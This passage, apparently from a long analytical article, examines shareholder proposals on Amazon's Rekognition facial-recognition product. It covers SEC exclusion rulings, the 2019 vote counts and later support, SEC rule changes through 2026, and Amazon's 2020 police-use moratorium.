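SEC staff did allow Amazon to leave two broader proposals off the ballot that season because they concerned ordinary business. The W. Andrew Mims Trust wanted the board to set up a committee on societal risk, which would review the possible social consequences of all Amazon's products and services and advise on strategy. Another shareholder wanted an annual report on Amazon's effect on communities.

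The committee proposal is a particularly good comparison for the Rekognition filings because Lewis and Mueller argued that case too, and staff answered it on 28 March, the same day as their first refusal on Rekognition. Lewis used Rekognition as an example of the risks the committee would oversee, citing evidence of bias and letters from members of Congress. But the proposal mentioned no product, and Lewis stressed that it took no position on any social policy issue. According to Bates and Envall, staff let Amazon omit it because it did not seem to centre on any issue that went beyond ordinary business.

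The test depended more on a proposal's subject than on how much it demanded, so shareholders could vote on stopping sales of a product but not on creating a committee to consider whether such products were harmful. This seems backwards if the aim is to protect management from interference, since a halt would restrict Amazon's business far more than another committee would. To meet the test, a filer had to choose a specific controversy and connect it to the company. Harrington was able to ask about the board's oversight of risk by limiting the question to Rekognition.

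That year, staff also refused to let Amazon omit a proposal on hate speech and offensive products and another on food waste. They had let Amazon exclude an earlier version of the food-waste proposal in 2018. According to JLens, the earlier version mainly made an economic case and told Amazon what steps to take, while the new one focused on climate change and hunger and left the methods to management. Staff did not explain the different result, so the new wording may not have been the only reason for it.

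### From staff review to no review

In November 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop giving their views on most companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals for the 2025–26 season (Hunter, 2026, *SEC Hangs Up Its Whistle on Shareholder Proposals*). Companies still had to notify the SEC before omitting a proposal, and they could get a reply by stating that they had a "reasonable basis" for the exclusion.

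Amazon used this procedure on 19 January 2026 for a proposal from the Oklahoma Tobacco Settlement Endowment Trust about differences in pay and health benefits between men and women. Mueller, still acting for Amazon, set out a detailed legal argument much like those of 2019. Staff replied on 30 January that they would not object, "based solely on" Amazon's representation that it had a reasonable basis to exclude the proposal. They expressed no view on the legal argument. The reply took eleven days, while in 2019 Amazon had waited more than two months for an answer about the societal-risk committee.

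*Resolution Rejections* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) reported that by 10 February, Amazon planned to exclude at least seven proposals on these terms. The proposals came from both supporters and opponents of social and environmental investing, and their subjects included artificial intelligence, human rights, lobbying and plastic pollution. Grogan-Fenn warned that the SEC's website listed all seven as having received responses, which readers could mistake for approval.

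One of the excluded proposals, from the American Baptist Home Mission Societies, touched on the same concern that had led the Brentwood sisters to file in 2018. It was about Amazon's AI services for Israel and the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. Mueller argued that it "addresses substantially the same subject matter" as proposals that shareholders had already voted on, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS*.

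Grogan-Fenn thought it quite possible that staff would have accepted three of these exclusions under the old process too: the two that Amazon based on weak support in earlier votes, and that of a lobbying proposal that Amazon rejected as an attempt to micromanage the company. But under the new process Amazon did not have to persuade anyone outside the company. If that process had applied in 2019, Amazon could have omitted both Rekognition proposals by stating that it had a reasonable basis for doing so, and the filers would have had to go to court to get a vote.

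Staff made the change permanent in August 2026. SEC chairman Paul Atkins had said none of the "dire predictions" about the new approach had come true in its first season, according to Law360's *SEC Staff Halt Responses To Proxy Proposal Exclusion Bids*.

On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. It argued that the rule exceeded the agency's legal authority, and that state law and companies' governing documents should determine the role of shareholder proposals. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) adds the policy argument that a federal rule has kept states and companies from developing their own. The SEC opened the plan to public comment for 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register.

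Opponents were still asking Congress to resist the plan on 1 December, when James McRitchie, a shareholder whose lobbying proposal Amazon had excluded that year, published talking points for meetings with lawmakers in *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026). If the Commission goes ahead, investors like the Brentwood sisters will lose the federal right to put a proposal in a company's proxy statement.

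## The vote and what followed

### The meeting

On Monday 20 May 2019, the ACLU wrote to Amazon's shareholders asking them to support both proposals, according to StateScoop's *ACLU urges Amazon shareholders to stop selling facial-recognition tech to government*. The ACLU wrote that the dangers "can only be fully addressed by stopping its use", so by its own argument the study requested in one of the proposals could not fully solve the problem. Six days earlier, San Francisco had become the first US city to vote to ban its agencies from using facial recognition.

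Shareholders met that Wednesday at Fremont Studios in Seattle, where Shankar Narayan of the ACLU of Washington presented the halt proposal. Narayan said that even perfectly accurate face surveillance "changes the balance of power between government and individuals", as quoted in CNN's *Amazon wins facial-recognition vote, but concerns about the tech aren't going away*. Sister Pat Mahoney had told CNN before the meeting that the sisters were hoping for "consciousness raising" among a broader group of shareholders.

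GeekWire reported that the meeting drew more protesters than in earlier years. They included La Resistencia, a group opposed to immigrant detention, which wanted Amazon to keep Rekognition away from ICE. Inside, an employee speaking for a climate proposal asked to address Jeff Bezos directly but did not get the chance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon shareholders vote down facial recognition, climate change proposals*.

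The same day, the House Committee on Oversight and Reform held a hearing on facial recognition. Smart Cities Dive (2019) reported that leaders of both parties agreed the technology needed evaluation and regulation. Unlike the shareholders, Congress could have forced Amazon to act.

Amazon announced at the meeting that both proposals had failed, but it did not publish the vote counts until Friday. In the meantime, TechCrunch reported, Narayan said the vote showed that "shareholders do not have confidence" in how executives understood the product's effect on civil rights, but the counts gave that claim little support.

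### The count

The votes below come from Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2019), the company's report to the SEC. The percentages show support for each proposal, calculated in three ways.

| | Halt proposal | Study proposal |
|---|---|---|
| For | 8,272,638 | 94,208,150 |
| Against | 328,206,303 | 239,591,730 |
| Abstaining | 5,524,451 | 8,203,512 |
| Support, counting abstentions | 2.42% | 27.55% |
| Support, ignoring abstentions | 2.46% | 28.22% |
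| Support, ignoring abstentions and Bezos's shares | 3.21% | 36.95% |

Amazon's rules use the first percentage to determine whether a proposal passes. A proposal needs a majority of the shares present and entitled to vote, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. All three calculations exclude about 85 million broker non-votes, which are shares whose owners gave their brokers no voting instructions.

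The last percentage uses Bezos's holding of 78,814,170 shares in February 2019, as listed in the ownership table in Amazon's proxy statement. It assumes that he still controlled all of them at the meeting and voted them against both proposals, which is likely but not on record. They made up 16% of Amazon's stock but 23% of the votes on each proposal, because many other shares were not voted.

The study proposal would have failed even if Bezos's shares had been excluded. But if Bezos had voted for it and everyone else had voted as they did, it would have passed with 50.6% of the vote. The same change would have raised support for the halt proposal to only about 25%.

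The campaigners preferred the most favorable figure. Open MIC's *In Strong Showing for First-of-its-Kind Shareholder Proposal* presented the result as proof that shareholders understood the risks of facial recognition. That is doubtful, because proposals on unrelated subjects won similar support. Shareholders rejected all twelve shareholder proposals on the ballot (several news reports counted eleven). With abstentions counted, the proposal for a Rekognition study came fourth, behind proposals to make special meetings easier to call (35.3%), to report on sexual-harassment policies (32.7%) and to report on climate change (29.8%), according to GeekWire's calculations. Proposals for reports on hate speech, the gender pay gap and food waste each won between 25% and 27%.

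It seems that about a quarter of the votes would have gone to almost any reasonable request for a report on a social issue. If so, the 27.5% vote is weaker evidence of shareholders' views on Rekognition than Open MIC believed. The halt proposal received the least support of the twelve proposals, just behind one asking directors to disclose their ideological perspectives.

### Why the study won so much more support

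At least 85.9 million shares, more than nine-tenths of those voted for the study, backed the study but not the halt. These shareholders were judging the same product on the same day, and the board had given nearly the same reply to both proposals, so they must have split their votes mostly because of what each proposal asked Amazon to do. The study would have cost a consultant's fee and left every decision with management. The halt would have closed a market to Amazon, and it was the only item on the ballot that asked the company to stop selling something.

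Proxy advisers, which many institutions pay to recommend how they should vote, may have widened the gap. The two dominant firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, both supported the climate proposal, according to a press release from its employee backers that GeekWire printed. News coverage of the meeting does not give their advice on Rekognition. They may have recommended voting for the study and against the halt. That would explain the gap and why the study finished only about two points behind the climate proposal, but this is a guess.

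Investors' explanations of later votes hint at such advice. PRI, a UN-supported network of investors, publishes its members' reasons for their votes. PRI's *AMAZON.COM, INC* records that in 2023 two asset managers, EFG and Anima, explained their support for the study in almost the same words, saying that shareholders "would benefit from increased transparency and disclosure" about human-rights risks. They probably took the sentence from a common source, most likely a proxy adviser.

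There is also little evidence of how the large funds voted. Vanguard held 6.2% of Amazon and BlackRock 5.2%, and both usually sided with management. Cook and Hale (2020), in *2019 ESG Proxy Voting Trends by 50 U.S. Fund Families*, found that five of the ten largest fund families, including these two, opposed more than 88% of environmental, social and governance proposals that season. Both firms therefore probably voted against both Rekognition proposals, but this is not confirmed. Even if they had voted all their shares against the study, switching those votes would have raised its support to only 44%.

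Other funds were far more willing to oppose management. On average, 50 large fund families supported such proposals 46% of the time, and four of them, including PIMCO and Allianz, did so more than 87% of the time. The halt proposal received 2.4% support, which suggests that even many investors who routinely vote for social proposals did not back it.

### A threshold the halt proposal missed

The vote count also affected which proposals could return. Under Rule 14a-8 as it stood in 2019, a company could exclude a proposal for three years if an earlier one on substantially the same subject had won less than 3% of the vote on its first attempt. The threshold rose to 6% on the second vote and 10% after that. The SEC ignores abstentions in this calculation, as the filer of another proposal on the 2019 ballot pointed out.

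The study proposal cleared all of these thresholds. The halt proposal won 2.46%, just short of the 3% it needed, so Amazon could have kept a repeat off the ballot. It would have reached 3% if about a third of the abstaining shares had been voted in favor. Leaving out Bezos's shares would also have put it above 3%, but the SEC's formula does not exclude a founder's shares.

The Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood then turned to a proposal about how Amazon vets its customers. Open MIC's *Amazon customer due diligence resolution 2020* (2020) uses the "Know Your Customer" checks that banks run to prevent money laundering as its model, and suggests that sellers of high-risk technology could do something similar. Besides Rekognition, the proposal covered Amazon's cloud services and Palantir's work for ICE, which was closer to the sisters' original concern about immigration. It asked for a report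 rather than an end to sales. In 2020 it won 32.0% of the vote, excluding abstentions, thirteen times the halt proposal's share the year before.

### The rise and fall of support

Harrington's request for a study returned to the ballot every year until 2024. Excluding abstentions, it won 32.1% in 2020 and 34.3% in 2021, based on the votes in Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2020) and *Form 8-K* (2021). It peaked at 40.69% in 2022, according to PRI. The vetting proposal stayed within about a percentage point of the study request each year and reached 40.3% in 2022, when the Brentwood sisters were its lead filer, according to ICCR's *Shareholder Proposals Appearing on the 2022 Amazon Proxy Ballot* (2022).

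Support for the study slipped to 37.48% in 2023, PRI reported. Based on the votes in Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2024), it then fell to 19.1%, and support for customer vetting was 16.8%.

Support for the two technology proposals fell more steeply than investors' declining support for social proposals in general can explain. Between 2021 and 2024, support for a report on Amazon's lobbying fell only from 34.9% to 29.7%, and support for a report on gender and racial pay rose. Amazon's own actions may be one reason for the steeper fall. The asset manager AllianceBernstein, which had voted for the Rekognition study in 2022, opposed the vetting proposal in 2023, writing in *Amazon.com, Inc* (2023) that the company's recent actions "largely address" the request. It is unclear how many other investors reasoned the same way.

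The collapse in support mattered more than it would have in 2019, because the SEC had raised its thresholds for resubmitting proposals in 2020. A proposal that shareholders had voted on three or more times in five years now needed 25% of the vote to be safe from exclusion, and both proposals fell short. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2025) lists eight shareholder proposals, none of them on Rekognition or customer vetting. The weak 2024 results may also have helped Amazon exclude the 2026 proposal on AI services for Israel and the Department of Homeland Security.

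### The moratorium and its gaps

Amazon continued to sell Rekognition to police after the 2019 vote. Orlando, its most ambitious police customer, ended its live-video trial that July, saying it could not spare the resources to configure and test the system.

On 10 June 2020 Amazon announced that police could not use Rekognition's facial recognition for one year. It said it hoped this would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Congress passed none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice.

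The moratorium was much narrower than the halt that shareholders had rejected, applying to police rather than every government agency. Amazon's terms limited it further, to police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people. Organisations that search for trafficking victims could also keep using the service. The moratorium did not mention immigration enforcement, the use that had led the Brentwood sisters to file their proposal.

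The shareholders who filed the 2023 study proposal complained that it was unclear whether the moratorium covered agencies other than the police. They cited a Government Accountability Office survey that found 19 of 24 federal agencies using facial recognition, according to ICCR. The figure shows how large the potential market was, but it includes software from any supplier, so it doesn't show how many agencies used Amazon's.

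In January 2024 the Justice Department's public list of its AI projects turned out to include an FBI project that planned to use Rekognition to find images and video containing nudity, weapons, explosives and other identifying information. Amazon replied that Rekognition has many features besides face comparison and that nothing in the entry indicated a breach of the moratorium. That is a fair answer, judging by the published description. But a federal investigative agency can still use much of the service without face comparison, the one feature Amazon restricted, and outsiders have little way of checking whether it stays within that limit.

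The moratorium has no end date, so Amazon can lift it at any time. Anima objected in 2023 that the company had not explained what it would do if Congress never legislated. Investors have since widened their questions to Amazon's AI business as a whole. In one proposal listed by PRI, they ask whether the company's sales of AI and cloud technology match its published principles on responsible AI.

### Whether the votes moved Amazon

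On 27 May 2020, the proposals for the study and for customer vetting each received nearly a third of shareholder votes. Amazon announced the moratorium two weeks later, but the timing alone does not show that the votes led to it.

But a Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd on 25 May, and protests against police violence spread across the country in those two weeks. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon acted two days later. Microsoft, which faced the same pressure as Amazon, said on 11 June, the day after Amazon's decision, that it would not sell the technology to US police without a national law.

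The investors themselves mostly explained the moratorium this way. The 2023 filers, who had reason to claim credit for it, described it as a response to the "growing movement against police brutality". Candriam, an asset manager that supported the study, linked it to the Black Lives Matter protests and to moves by other large technology firms.

Amazon's choice of action also suggests that the votes were not the main cause of its decision. If the board had been responding to shareholders, it would most naturally have commissioned the study, which was cheap and had won far more support. Amazon instead adopted a limited version of the proposal to halt sales, which had won 2.4% of the vote. Investors were still asking for the study four years later.

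The shareholder campaign may still have made the moratorium more likely. It raised Rekognition with directors repeatedly over two years and, together with the ACLU's test, the MIT audit and the employees' protest, made the product an obvious target once police technology became a national issue. The effect of the votes is hard to separate from that of the other pressure, most of which would have existed without them.

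If the proposals themselves changed anything, it was more likely the police guidelines that Amazon published in February 2019, two months after the filings and while its lawyers were trying to keep both proposals off the ballot. Amazon also disclosed a plan to cut delivery emissions two months after its employees filed the climate proposal. "I have no doubt that was because of us", the engineer Weston Fribley told the Los Angeles Times. The timing is weaker evidence for Rekognition, because the MIT audit had appeared only weeks before the guidelines and gave Amazon another reason to respond.
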